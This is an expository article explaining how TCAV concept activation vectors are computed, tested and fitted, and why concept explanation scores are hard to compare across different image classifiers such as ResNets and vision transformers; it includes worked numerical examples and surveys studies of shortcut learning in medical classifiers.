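# Concept activation vectors and the difficulty of comparing concept explanations across neural networks

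## What concept explanations measure and why people compare them across models

A concept explanation accounts for a neural network's prediction in terms of concepts, which are properties that people can name. For example, it might give a number for how much "striped" matters when a network labels a photograph "zebra", or how much irregular pigment matters when a network labels a picture of a mole "melanoma". A user normally specifies a concept by collecting example images that show it. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues introduced the best-known method, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017).

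Most work on concept explanations concerns one network at a time. People who choose, update or inspect networks usually have several to compare, and want to know whether they all depend on the same concepts. This comparison is difficult because TCAV and most related methods represent a concept as a direction inside one network.

### Layers, activations and the head

An image network computes its answer in a sequence of steps called layers. The first layer turns the pixel values into a list of numbers, and each later layer turns the previous list into a new one. The last layer produces the logits, one raw score per class, which a fixed formula converts into probabilities. The numbers a layer produces for an image are that layer's activations. If a layer produces 2,048 of them, each image becomes a point in a 2,048-dimensional space called the layer's activation space.

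Anyone can cut the chain at a layer $l$ and write the network as two functions, one after the other. The first part, $f_l$, takes the image $x$ to the activations at layer $l$. The rest, which Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, call the "remaining net", takes those activations to the logits. A common name for it is the head. For class $k$:

$$\text{logit}_k(x) = h_{l,k}(f_l(x))$$

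The cut changes nothing in the network. After an early layer the head is long and complicated, while after the penultimate layer it is a single linear map. (The letters vary between papers: *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) uses $h$ for the first part and $g$ for the head.)

A gradient lists how sensitive an output is to each activation in a layer. For example, if a layer has 2,048 activations, the gradient of the "zebra" logit at that layer has 2,048 entries. Each entry is the rate at which the logit changes when one activation rises and the others stay fixed. If raising an activation by 0.01 raises the logit by 0.02, its entry is 2. The gradient also gives the effect of changing many activations at once, which is the sum of each entry multiplied by the change in its activation. This sum is exact for very small changes but only approximate for larger ones, unless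 the head is linear.

### Where in the image, and what about it

The older family of explanations, pixel attribution, describes how individual pixels influence a logit. The simplest version takes the gradient of the logit with respect to every pixel and displays the result as a heatmap, often called a saliency map. Other versions divide the logit among the pixels by different rules, but they also produce a picture that highlights the influential regions.

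*CRAFT* (2022) states the usual criticism of attribution maps, that they reveal "where" a model looks but not "what" it sees there. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) gives the example of bird classification, where heatmaps for different species look almost identical because they tend to highlight the head or upper body. The heatmaps don't show whether the model relied on the colour, the texture or the shape of the beak, and, as *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) points out, the viewer has to guess.

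Kim and colleagues tested how well people read these saliency maps. They trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption at the bottom, which was sometimes wrong, and used accuracy on caption-free images to work out whether a network relied on the picture or the caption. Fifty online workers then looked at the maps and rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network. Their ratings were right 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. This failure differs somewhat from the bird case, because the caption had its own place in the image, so seeing which area the map highlighted should have been enough to answer correctly. The test covered only two kinds of map and two of the networks.

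Heatmaps sometimes work when the thing of interest occupies its own patch of the image. They work much less well for a property that is spread across the image or shares its region with other properties. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues argue in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* that many dermatological concepts are like this. For example, "multiple colours of pigment" and "atypical pigment network" can describe the same few millimetres of skin.

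Concept attribution attributes a model's output to concepts instead of pixels. TCAV, for instance, estimates how the "zebra" logit changes as an image's activations move towards "striped", then summarises the results over all the zebra images as a single number for "striped".

### Why a concept needs a place to live

Computing a model's sensitivity to a concept is easy when the concept is one of the model's inputs. If a model predicts loan defaults from age and income, its sensitivity to age is one entry of the gradient. But an image network receives a colour photograph 224 pixels on a side as 150,528 numbers, none of which measures stripes, so researchers have to construct a quantity that represents stripes before they can compute the network's sensitivity to them.

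A concept vector is awkward to build in pixel space because no single direction there corresponds to "more striped". Stripes can run at any angle, at any width and in any part of the image, so a pixel that is black in one striped photograph may be white in another. The average of enough striped photographs is close to grey.

Hidden layers look more promising than the input because the network has already combined pixels into larger patterns there. Kim and colleagues build on earlier findings that simple linear classifiers can detect meaningful properties from a layer's activations. These findings suggest that a concept often corresponds, at least roughly, to a direction in activation space, called the concept activation vector (CAV). The approach is also practical, because the network's existing head connects the direction to the logits, the network needs no retraining, and a few examples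 can be enough (30 images per concept in one of Kim and colleagues' tests). Some newer methods define concepts in the input, using a dictionary of patterns rather than one direction, but most methods use a hidden layer.

A concept explanation describes only the layer and network it was computed from. How much this matters depends partly on what a layer contains, which differs between the two main designs of image network.

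### Grids of channels and sets of tokens

A convolutional network slides small filters across the image. Each filter produces a map, called a channel, of how strongly it responded at each position. A layer's activations form a grid with one value per channel at each position. According to Mucsányi and colleagues, the last such grid in ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, has 7 by 7 positions and 2,048 channels, or 100,352 numbers when flattened into a single vector. The network then averages each channel over the 49 positions and passes the resulting 2,048 numbers to the final linear layer.

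A vision transformer (ViT) divides an image into patches instead of sliding filters across it. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) turned each square patch into a vector, called a token. An image of $H$ by $W$ pixels gives $N = HW/P^2$ patches of side $P$, so a 224-pixel square with 16-pixel patches gives 196. They added a "class" token, not tied to any patch, and the classifier uses that token's final state to make its prediction. In ViT-Base, each token has 768 numbers at each of the 12 layers, so a layer contains 197 tokens and 151,296 numbers in all.

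The designs also differ in how they combine information from different parts of an image. Each position in a convolutional layer draws on its immediate neighbourhood, so the network combines information from the whole image gradually, over successive layers. A transformer uses a step called self-attention, which lets every token draw on every other token from the first layer.

In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021) compared the layers of vision transformers (ViTs) with those of ResNets, which are convolutional networks. They fed the same images to both and compared which images each layer places close together. This comparison does not require the two layers to have matching axes. The lower half of the ResNet's layers resembled roughly the lowest quarter of the ViT's, and the upper half resembled about the next third.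 The remaining ViT layers did not closely resemble any ResNet layer. The middle layer is therefore a different stage of processing in each network, and some ViT layers may have no good counterpart in the ResNet.

### What people want from a comparison

Accuracy alone can be a poor guide for choosing between two classifiers. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared two that scored almost the same on the category "horse" in a standard benchmark, with average precision of 80.45% and 81.60%. The first, an older, non-neural design called a Fisher vector model, relied largely on a source tag, a line of text in the corner of about a fifth of the benchmark's horse pictures. The second, a neural network, relied on the horse and rider. When the researchers pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the first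 classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse". Pixel heatmaps revealed its reliance on the tag because the tag sits in a corner.

Other shortcuts are not confined to one part of the image. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, examined a network that distinguishes binge drinkers from other people by their brain scans with 60% accuracy, and identified the person's sex as a shortcut. They also describe a hypothetical case in which the more accurate of two models relies mainly on the scanner's settings, a concern for anyone choosing between models by accuracy. Networks of equal accuracy can also differ internally, as Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025) emphasise in *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*. They add that most existing similarity measures give a single number for a pair of layers and do not show what the layers have in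 common.

The same question applies to a single network before and after retraining. Developers commonly start from a public, pretrained network and fine-tune it, continuing its training on their own, smaller dataset. *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (2022) reports that the pretrained network's biases tend to persist after fine-tuning, even when the new dataset is free of them. Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, also found inherited biases, but could correct them with fairly small changes to the fine-tuning data, often with little loss of performance. A developer therefore cannot assume that fine-tuning will either preserve or remove a bias, and has to check the network before and after.

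Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, give an idea of how such a check can go. They trained 15 melanoma classifiers on one dataset, using three architectures and five training runs of each. Instead of a direction in a layer, they used an image generator with a control for each of seven dermatological concepts, turned up "pigmentation", and recorded the melanoma logit. It rose in all 15 classifiers, by 3.12 on average, and in all six classifiers that they trained on a second dataset. (The control was not clean. It also changed other features of the skin, one of them more than pigmentation itself, so what survived retraining is a response to a bundle.)

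They also ran TCAV, which gave far less stable results. The TCAV results for the seven concepts had an average rank correlation of 0.32 between training runs of the same architecture and 0.07 between different classifiers. The image-editing method had correlations of 0.88 and 0.72. Some of the disagreement under TCAV may reflect real differences between the classifiers, but much of it probably comes from the measurement, since the image-editing method gave fairly similar results across classifiers.

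Auditors of finished products have the least control over what they compare. DeGrave and colleagues examined five dermatology AI systems, two of them smartphone apps, with different architectures and training data. All five responded to the darkness of a lesion's pigment, but only three used atypical pigment networks in dermoscopic images (close-ups through a specialised magnifier). The audit also found dependence on the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photograph. To compare the systems on the same basis, the team trained ten image generators, one for each system on each of two datasets, and two dermatologists described thousands of altered images. A concept score that needs a few dozen examples would take much less work, but the comparison would be valid only if scores from all five architectures meant the same thing.

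### Two "striped" vectors

Suppose someone finds a "striped" direction in ResNet-50 just before its final linear layer, and another in the class token of ViT-Base. The first is a list of 2,048 numbers and the second a list of 768. The first list cannot be applied to the second network, because 1,280 of its entries would have nothing to multiply.

Even if two layers are the same size, a concept direction from one may be wrong for the other. For example, two tiny networks, A and B, might each have two activations in the chosen layer. In A, the first activation rises with stripes and the second with water. B is identical except that the two activations are swapped, so both networks give the same logits for every image. The "striped" direction is (1, 0) in A and (0, 1) in B. If the gradient of the "zebra" logit is (3, −1) in A, it is (−1, 3) in B. Each network's own direction gives the correct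 sensitivity of 3. Applying A's direction to B gives −1, which wrongly implies that stripes lower the "zebra" logit.

Ordinary training does not ensure that two networks put the same property on the same axis, even when they share an architecture and a dataset. A property that lies along one axis in the first network may be spread over hundreds in the second. Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues (2026) state in *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries* that such representations are typically not comparable across architectures.

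Researchers usually fit a separate concept vector in each network from the same example images and compare only the final scores. A TCAV score is a fraction between 0 and 1, so any two scores are easy to compare numerically. But if stripes score 0.9 in one network and 0.6 in another, the gap could come from a difference in how much stripes matter to each network or from any of the steps used to produce the scores.

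## Computing a TCAV score step by step

Kim and colleagues compute a TCAV score in five steps. They collect example images, record the network's activations for them, fit a direction to those activations, measure how the class logit responds to movement along that direction, and count how often the response is positive. The steps after the first all take place in one layer of the network, which the user has to choose. The index $l$ in the formulas marks quantities that depend on that choice.

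### From example images to a direction

The user starts with a positive set $P_C$ of images that show the concept $C$, such as photographs of striped objects, and a negative set $N$, usually random photographs. Together they form the probe set. The images don't have to come from the network's training data, and the concept doesn't have to be one of its classes. Both sets can be small. The tutorial *TCAV Image* for Captum, a software library that implements the method, has 120 images per set, and Li's *Detecting Concepts* describes an example with 50.

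The first part of the network, $f_l$, turns each image into a point in the activation space of layer $l$, so the two sets of images become two clouds of points:

$$\{f_l(x) : x \in P_C\} \quad \text{and} \quad \{f_l(x) : x \in N\}$$

(For a convolutional layer, Kim and colleagues first flatten the grid of activations into one long vector.) A linear classifier then learns to tell the clouds apart. It gives every activation a weight, adds up the weighted activations and a constant, and answers "striped" when the total is positive:

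$$w \cdot a + b > 0$$

The points where the total is zero form a flat boundary between the clouds. The weight vector $w$ is perpendicular to this boundary and points to the striped side. Rescaling $w$ to length 1 gives the CAV, $v_C^l$, which has one entry for each activation in the layer. Other ways of fitting the direction can give different vectors.

The classifier produces a vector for any two sets of images, even two random ones, so users need to check what the vector represents. One check is the classifier's accuracy on images it was not fitted to. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) puts typical accuracy at 80–95%. As another check, Kim and colleagues sorted images by how closely their activations aligned with a CAV. Among pictures of stripes sorted by a CAV for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes, which suggests that the vector represented suits and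 ties as well as the people wearing them.

High accuracy shows that the layer contains information that separates the examples, but the network may not use this information to recognise zebras. The method therefore also needs the gradient.

### From the direction to a score

The head $h_{l,k}$ turns the activations at layer $l$ into the logit for class $k$. The conceptual sensitivity of an image $x$ is the rate at which this logit changes as the image's activations move along the CAV:

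$$S_{C,k,l}(x) = \left.\frac{d}{dt}\, h_{l,k}\big(f_l(x) + t\, v_C^l\big)\right|_{t=0} = v_C^l \cdot \nabla h_{l,k}(f_l(x))$$

Here $t$ is the distance moved along the CAV. In practice, the software computes the gradient of the logit at layer $l$, multiplies each entry by the matching entry of the CAV and adds up the products. As Li points out, the sign of the sum depends only on the angle between the gradient and the CAV. It is positive when the angle is below 90 degrees, which means that moving the activations towards "striped" raises the "zebra" logit, and negative when the angle is larger.

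The sensitivity describes one image. To describe a class, Kim and colleagues take a set $X_k$ of images with that label and report the fraction with a positive sensitivity:

$$\text{TCAV}_{C,k,l} = \frac{\text{number of images in } X_k \text{ with positive } S_{C,k,l}}{\text{number of images in } X_k}$$

A score of 0.8 for "striped" and "zebra" means that a small step towards "striped" raises the "zebra" logit for 80% of the zebra photographs. It doesn't mean that stripes account for 80% of the prediction. A score near 0 means that the step usually lowers the logit, and a score near 0.5 means that it has no consistent effect. However, a sensitivity of exactly zero doesn't count as positive, so the score is also 0 if the logit doesn't respond to the concept at all.

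| Symbol | Meaning | Carries $l$? |
|---|---|---|
| $x$, $X_k$ | an image; the images of class $k$ | no |
| $P_C$, $N$ | the concept examples and the negative examples | no |
| $f_l$ | the network up to layer $l$ | yes |
| $h_{l,k}$ | the head, from layer $l$ to the logit of class $k$ | yes |
| $v_C^l$ | the CAV | yes |
| $S_{C,k,l}(x)$ | the conceptual sensitivity of one image | yes |
| $\text{TCAV}_{C,k,l}$ | the TCAV score | yes |

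The notation has no index for the network because Kim and colleagues explain one network at a time. In a comparison, every symbol indexed by $l$ would need a second index for the network, and only the images would stay the same.

### A worked example

Suppose a layer has two activations, $a_1$ and $a_2$, and the head multiplies them, so the "zebra" logit is $a_1 a_2$. To keep the arithmetic short, this example uses a mean-difference CAV, which points from the average activations of the random examples to those of the concept examples.

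If the striped images average (5, 1) and the random images average (1, 4), the difference is (4, −3). Its length is 5, so the CAV is (0.8, −0.6). Moving towards "striped" therefore raises the first activation and lowers the second.

The gradient of $a_1 a_2$ is $(a_2, a_1)$. It differs from image to image, which is why the sensitivities differ too. For each image the sensitivity is $0.8a_2 - 0.6a_1$:

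| Activations of the zebra image | Gradient | Sensitivity | Positive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 0.2 | yes |
| (2, 1) | (1, 2) | −0.4 | no |
| (1, 2) | (2, 1) | 1.0 | yes |
| (1, 3) | (3, 1) | 1.8 | yes |
| (2, 2) | (2, 2) | 0.4 | yes |

Four of the five sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 4/5, or 0.8.

### What counting signs leaves out

The score depends only on the sign of each sensitivity, not its magnitude. In the example, the image with a sensitivity of 1.8 counts as much as the one with 0.2, and the score would still be 4/5 if the 1.8 were 0.001. A concept that raises the logit slightly in every image therefore gets a higher score than one that raises it a lot in most images and lowers it in a few.

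Kim and colleagues mention that a user could take magnitude into account instead. Captum's documentation, *Concept-based Interpretability*, defines a second score that does this. It divides the sum of the positive sensitivities by the sum of the absolute values of all the sensitivities. In the example, this gives 3.4/3.8, or about 0.89.

Raw magnitudes can mislead, though, because they depend on the scale of a network's activations. If a second network had activations ten times as large and a head that compensated, both networks would give the same logits for every image, but the second network's sensitivities would be a tenth the size. The fraction of positive signs and Captum's ratio would not change.

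The sensitivity also describes only very small steps. At the point (1, 1) it is 0.2, so the logit starts to rise as the activations move towards "striped", but a full step of length 1 leads to (1.8, 0.4), where the logit has fallen from 1 to 0.72. Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, found that this matters in a real network. They trained the network on images of lymph-node tissue after increasing the contrast of the cancerous samples, then changed the contrast of individual images by 3% and recorded how the prediction moved. At an early layer, TCAV's sensitivities had a rank correlation of −0.09 with the recorded changes, which is no better than chance. A version that takes a finite step along the CAV and runs the head again reached 0.85. TCAV improved at later layers, ordering about 70% of image pairs correctly, but the finite-step version did better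 at every layer they tested.

Counting signs is also unstable when sensitivities are close to zero, because a tiny change in the CAV can turn a "yes" into a "no". *$\alpha$-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) replaces the yes-or-no vote with a smooth curve, $\Phi(\alpha S)$, which is about 0 for strongly negative sensitivities, 1/2 at zero and about 1 for strongly positive ones. Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\alpha$ sets the curve's steepness. With $\alpha = 1$, the five images in the example get 0.58, 0.34, 0.84, 0.96 and 0.66, which average 0.68. As $\alpha$ grows, the average approaches the ordinary score of 0.8.

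### Testing whether a score could be chance

The negative set is usually a random sample, so the CAV depends on which images are drawn. Suppose the random images in the example had averaged (2, 5) instead of (1, 4). The CAV would then be (0.6, −0.8), and the sensitivities would be −0.2, −1.0, 0.4, 1.0 and −0.4. The score would fall from 4/5 to 2/5 with no change in the network, the concept images or the zebra images.

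Kim and colleagues therefore fit the CAV many times, typically 500, each time with a new batch of random images, and compute a score from each. If the concept matters, the scores should be consistent. They check this with a two-sided t-test, which compares the average score with 0.5, taking account of how much the scores vary and how many there are:

$$t = \frac{\bar{T} - 0.5}{s/\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $\bar{T}$ is the average of the $n$ scores and $s$ is their standard deviation. A $t$ far from zero is unlikely if the true average is 0.5. The test is two-sided, so scores consistently below 0.5 also count as significant.

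They also apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, $m$, because many tests will produce some significant results by chance. They use $m = 2$, so a threshold of 0.05 becomes 0.025. Li instead sets $m$ to the number of concepts tested. Comparing seven concepts at three layers of two networks would involve 42 tests, so by the same logic it would need a much stricter threshold than either of these.

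In the original paper, "dotted" got a high score for "zebra" at one layer of GoogLeNet, a convolutional network, and the test rejected it. But with 500 runs, a concept can pass the test fairly easily. If the scores averaged 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.1, $t$ would be about 4.5, which is highly significant, even though the concept would have almost no consistent effect. The runs also share the same concept images, so the test can't show whether a different collection of striped photographs would have given a different answer.

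Many users now compare the concept's scores with null scores instead of with 0.5. They fit CAVs to random images in place of the concept images, then test whether the two groups of scores differ. Li recommends this, with at least 10 random sets. Captum's tutorial also runs a two-sample test, but its second sample is the scores for the random side of the same classifiers. That side's vector is the CAV reversed, so its score is 1 minus the concept's score (0.98 and 0.02 in one of the tutorial's results), and the test in effect still compares the concept's scores with 0.5. The number of runs also varies. Kim and colleagues set it to 2 in the example on their code page.

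Pfau and colleagues doubt that TCAV's t-test works at all. They picked pairs of concepts and classes that seemed unrelated, colours for "apron" and textures for "great white shark", and tested them at five layers of GoogLeNet. The t-test found a significant effect every time. They propose a permutation test, which shuffles the labels "concept" and "not concept" among the example images, refits the CAV, and records how often the shuffled labels give a score at least as far from neutral as the real labels do. With this test, TCAV's rate of significant results for the shark fell from 100% to 60%. Also replacing TCAV's sensitivity with their finite-step version lowered the rate to 13%, and then correcting for multiple tests lowered it to zero. Nobody knows whether GoogLeNet really ignores colour in aprons or texture in sharks, so some of the significant results may be correct. Still, a test that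 finds an effect at every layer for both pairs does little to distinguish concepts that matter to a class from those that don't.

*On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* shows that using more random images per run makes the CAV steadier, with its variance falling in inverse proportion to the number of random images. In most of the experiments, however, the variance of the TCAV score levelled off. The paper attributes this to images with sensitivities near zero, whose signs keep changing from run to run however precise the CAV becomes. It therefore recommends dividing the random images among several runs and averaging the scores.

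Schnoor and colleagues instead recommend using all the images to fit one CAV. The two recommendations are compatible because Schnoor and colleagues also replace the vote with their smooth curve, which removes the flipping. If the sensitivities are normally distributed from sample to sample, as they assume, their method can match the average of the multi-run score with about a third less variance. Averaging several runs is probably still better for the ordinary TCAV score.

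### Relative CAVs

Related concepts often have CAVs that point in similar directions. Striped, dotted and meshed images are all patterned, so a classifier that separates any one of them from random photographs may partly learn to detect patterns in general. Kim and colleagues deal with this by replacing the random images with examples of the competing concepts. To get a relative CAV for stripes, they train the classifier to separate striped images from a pool of dotted and meshed ones. The rest of the procedure is the same.

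A relative score measures the effect of a different change, so it can differ greatly from a score computed against random images. In the worked example, suppose that dotted images average (5, 4). The direction from dotted to striped is then (0, −1), and the sensitivity of every zebra image is $-a_1$, which is negative. The relative score for "striped" is therefore 0, whereas the score against random images was 4/5. Both are correct, because moving from a typical image towards stripes usually raises the logit in this network, but exchanging dots for stripes lowers it.

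Kim and colleagues used relative CAVs for many of their published results, including those for textures in GoogLeNet and Inception V3, another convolutional network. A new score is comparable with one of theirs only if it uses the same negative set as well as the same concept.

### The original evidence

The results for these two networks were mostly as expected. "Red" mattered for fire engines, "striped" for zebras and "Siberian husky" for dogsleds. For dumbbells, "arms" mattered more than the other concepts tested, which fits earlier images generated from a network in which dumbbells came with an arm attached. *FastCAV* (2025) repeats some of these tests with two ways of fitting the CAV and again finds that "red" matters most for fire engines and that "striped" matters for zebras. The agreement is reassuring, but nobody independently knew what these networks relied on, and a method that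 merely reproduced the associations in the photographs would also have given the expected results.

Kim and colleagues tried to get round this with the captioned pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers. They trained four networks on these pictures. In one training set the caption always matched the picture, and in the others they replaced it with a random word at different rates. They took high accuracy on pictures without captions as a sign that a network relied on the picture.

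The experiment used one CAV for the picture, fitted to images of the class, and one for the caption, fitted to captions surrounded by shuffled pixels. For cabs, all four networks did well on images without captions, and the picture's TCAV score was high in all four. For cucumbers, networks trained with less reliable captions were more accurate on images without captions, and their TCAV scores for the picture were also higher.

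This is decent evidence that TCAV scores can follow a real change in what a network relies on. But the case was easy, because the two concepts occupied separate parts of the image and the picture concept was almost identical to the class. The ground truth was also approximate, since accuracy on images without captions shows whether a network needs the caption but not how strongly each logit responds to it. The four networks differed in their training data rather than their architecture, so the experiment doesn't show whether a score of 0.8 in a ResNet means the same as 0.8 in a vision transformer.

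TCAV did worse in a controlled test in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, by Goyal, Feder and colleagues, including Kim (2019). They trained networks to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, using red and green bars. When the colours were evenly divided between the classes, the network ignored colour and TCAV correctly gave it no importance. In a second dataset, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green. The network still ignored colour, and its predictions stayed the same when the researchers recoloured the bars, but the TCAV score for colour was 1.0. They suspect that the correlation between colour and class caused the error. If most of the green examples are vertical bars, a classifier can separate them from the rest partly by their orientation, and the resulting "green" CAV will point partly towards "vertical". The caption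 experiment could easily have failed to reveal this problem, because shuffling the pixels around the captions removed the pictures that went with them.

The 50 online workers saw saliency maps from two of the four caption networks, one trained with fully reliable captions and one with random captions, and did barely better than guessing. They were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. They never saw TCAV scores, so the study doesn't show that people would have understood those better.

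Finally, Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, from 0 (none) to 4 (most severe). For grade 4, the scores were high for the signs that doctors look for and low for an irrelevant one. For grade 1, a sign that doctors associate with grade 2 also scored fairly high. The network often mistook grade 1 for grade 2, so the score was a plausible explanation for the error, and the doctor they consulted said she would like to reduce the weight the network gives that sign. But nobody made that change or tested whether altering the sign in the images would affect the grade. The case shows that an expert could use the scores, but not whether the scores were correct.

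Storås and Sundgaard (2024), in *Looking into Concept Explanation Methods for Diabetic Retinopathy Classification*, tried the same task with public data and a different convolutional network, DenseNet-121. They used 45 positive and 45 negative images per concept and 20 negative sets, and took the activations from the last block before the prediction layer. For grade 1, the top concept was microaneurysms (tiny bulges in the blood vessels), as the diagnostic criteria would suggest. For grade 2, the top concept was a blood-vessel abnormality that doctors mainly associate with grade 3. In both studies, a sign of a more severe grade scored high at a milder one, but the sign and the grade differed between the studies. The networks may have learned different things, but the studies also used different training images, concept examples and negative sets, and any of these could explain the difference.

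## Fitting the concept direction: examples and classifiers

Even for a fixed network and layer, a CAV depends on the example images and the rule that turns their activations into a direction. Users often keep the software's default rule, but changing it can move a score from 1 to nearly 0.5.

### Classifier weights or a difference of means

The original TCAV code fits a linear support vector machine (SVM) by default, according to Wenkmann and Garreau in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*. An SVM is a classifier whose boundary leaves the widest gap between the two sets of examples. Several newer methods, including *ConEx* (2026), which draws heatmaps for individual concepts, use a mean-difference CAV instead of a classifier. *FastCAV* subtracts the mean of all the examples instead of the mean of the negative ones, which gives a shorter vector in the same direction.

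Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, argue that classifier weights make poor concept directions. Let each row of a matrix $A$ hold the activations for one image, and let the vector $t$ hold the labels, +1 with the concept and −1 without it. Ridge regression, one of the classifiers they test, looks for the weights $h$ that minimise

$$\|t - Ah - b\| + \lambda\|h\|$$

where $b$ is a constant term and $\lambda$ penalises large weights. The mean-difference CAV minimises

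$$\|A - t h^\top - b\|$$

In the first formula, $h$ contains the weights for predicting the label from the activations. In the second, it measures how much each activation changes when the label changes. The solution of the second is the covariance between the activations and the label, divided by the variance of the label. For yes/no labels, this is the difference between the mean activations of the two classes.

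A classifier can give weight to activations that have nothing to do with the concept. Suppose that one activation measures stripes plus brightness, and another measures brightness alone. Subtracting the second from the first leaves only the stripes, so a good classifier has weights (1, −1). But adding stripes to an image changes only the first activation, so the concept's direction is (1, 0). The mean difference recovers this direction, provided the striped photographs are no brighter than the others. If the gradient of the "zebra" logit is (1, 2), the sensitivity is 1 along the mean difference and −1 along the classifier's weights. Pahde and colleagues use the term "distractor" for anything in the activations that is unrelated to the concept label, such as brightness here. They take the argument from brain imaging, where researchers had found the same flaw in classifier weights.

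The demonstrations use points in a plane. The concept moves a point one unit along the horizontal axis, and everything else is random noise. One experiment stretches the horizontal axis by a factor of 1,000. The horizontal part of the mean difference grows by the same factor, as it should. But a classifier then makes the same predictions with a horizontal weight only a thousandth as large, so its weights turn away from the concept. If they were (1, 0.1) before the stretch, about 6 degrees from the concept direction, they become (0.001, 0.1), more than 89 degrees from it. The proof covers logistic regression without a penalty on large weights. Bringing all activations to a common scale before fitting avoids this problem, but users commonly skip that step.

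The other experiment uses noise along a slanted line. The difference between the group means stays horizontal whatever the slant, but the best linear classifier tilts. If the noise has a variance of 1 along a 45-degree diagonal, plus 0.1 in every direction, the classifier's weights are about (1, −0.83), which is 40 degrees from horizontal. The weighted sum has the same gap between the two groups as the horizontal coordinate alone, but it separates them better because its variance within each group is 0.18 instead of 0.6.

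The tilt also affects TCAV scores. Pahde and colleagues built a linear model whose output doesn't change along the concept's direction. The model's sensitivity was zero along the mean difference, but along the SVM's weights it depended on the angle of the noise. A linear model's sensitivity along a given direction is the same for every input, so a tilted CAV gives a TCAV score of 0 or 1 for a concept that has no effect.

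### Tests on trained networks

To test trained networks, they needed a known concept direction, so they made pairs of images that differ only in the concept. They added a timestamp to photographs of skin lesions, brightened X-rays of hands, and swapped one part of computer-drawn birds from the FunnyBirds dataset. The change in activations within each pair served as the true direction. They measured its cosine similarity with the CAV, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. In VGG16, an older convolutional network, the mean difference was closer to the true direction than the SVM's weights were at all 13 convolutional layers and on all three datasets. Two other convolutional networks, ResNet18 and EfficientNet-B0, showed the same trend.

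This test somewhat favours the mean difference, because the average of many before-and-after changes is itself a difference of two means. Still, the definition suits TCAV, which is meant to measure how a logit changes when a concept is added.

Pahde and colleagues also used the birds to check the TCAV score. Each of the ten classes has one defining part, such as a red wing of a certain shape, and the other parts are random, so an accurate network has to use the defining part. They reported the score's distance from 0.5, which is 0.5 at most. ResNet18, VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0 all reached this maximum with the mean difference, but only ResNet18 did with classifier CAVs. In VGG16, for example, noise from irrelevant parts of the image outweighed the correct response to some wings and gave the sensitivity the wrong sign. Noise mattered less in ResNet18 because its response covered the whole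 image.

Anyone comparing the three networks with classifier CAVs could have concluded that ResNet18 depended most on these concepts, although all three had to use them. (The measure has a gap of its own. It ignores the sign, so a score of 0 would also have counted as perfect.)

A repair experiment provides evidence that doesn't depend on how one defines the true direction. The team trained networks on data that encouraged them to use the timestamp as a shortcut for melanoma, then fine-tuned them with a penalty on any sensitivity along the CAV. With a good CAV, this should stop a network from relying on the timestamp. VGG16's accuracy on images that all carried the timestamp rose from 28% to 69% with the mean difference, but only to 30–37% with four kinds of classifier. When the shortcut was the brightness of the X-rays, however, logistic regression did better than the mean difference, with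 ResNet18 reaching 74% rather than 67%. For real sticking plasters in the skin photographs, all the methods gave similar accuracy.

In the same tests, however, the SVM was better at separating images with the concept from images without it, which is what classifiers are built to do. Pahde and colleagues suggest using classifier CAVs to detect whether a concept is present. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes cases in which two groups of activations overlap heavily along the mean-difference line, yet a linear classifier separates them fairly well.

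If a classifier separates the images used to fit it, that is only weak evidence that it has found the concept's direction. In *Probing the Probes* (2025), logistic regression separated the fitting images perfectly for all 148 concepts, because the layers had far more activations than there were examples. Accuracy on new images is more informative, but it still measures how well the classifier detects the concept, not how well its direction represents the concept.

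### How many random examples to use

The finding that a CAV's variance falls as $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of random images, rests on a theorem by Wenkmann and Garreau. They keep the concept images fixed, assume that the CAV, $v_N$, settles on some limit $v_\infty$ as $N$ grows, and prove for logistic regression that the remaining error follows a normal distribution:

$$\sqrt{N}\,(v_N - v_\infty) \to \mathcal{N}(0, \Sigma)$$

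Using four times as many random images halves the typical error. Similar results have been derived for SVMs and for the mean difference. The direction approached as random images are added still depends on the concept images, so adding more random photographs can't make up for a poor set of striped ones.

The fitting rule affects how much adding random images reduces the variance in practice. Based on curves of the form $a/N + b$ fitted to the measured variance for stripes, zigzags and dots in ResNet-50, going from 10 to 200 random images at one layer cuts the variance by about 94% for the mean difference, but by only about 36% for a classifier trained with the SVM's loss function. One possible reason for the smaller reduction is that the proofs assume the software finds the best possible classifier, whereas training may stop before reaching it.

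Even with a steady CAV, images with sensitivities near zero can keep the score unsteady. Each image's sensitivity is roughly normal around a limit $s$, with a variance of $V/N$. The chance that it counts as positive is therefore about

$$\Phi\left(s\sqrt{N/V}\right)$$

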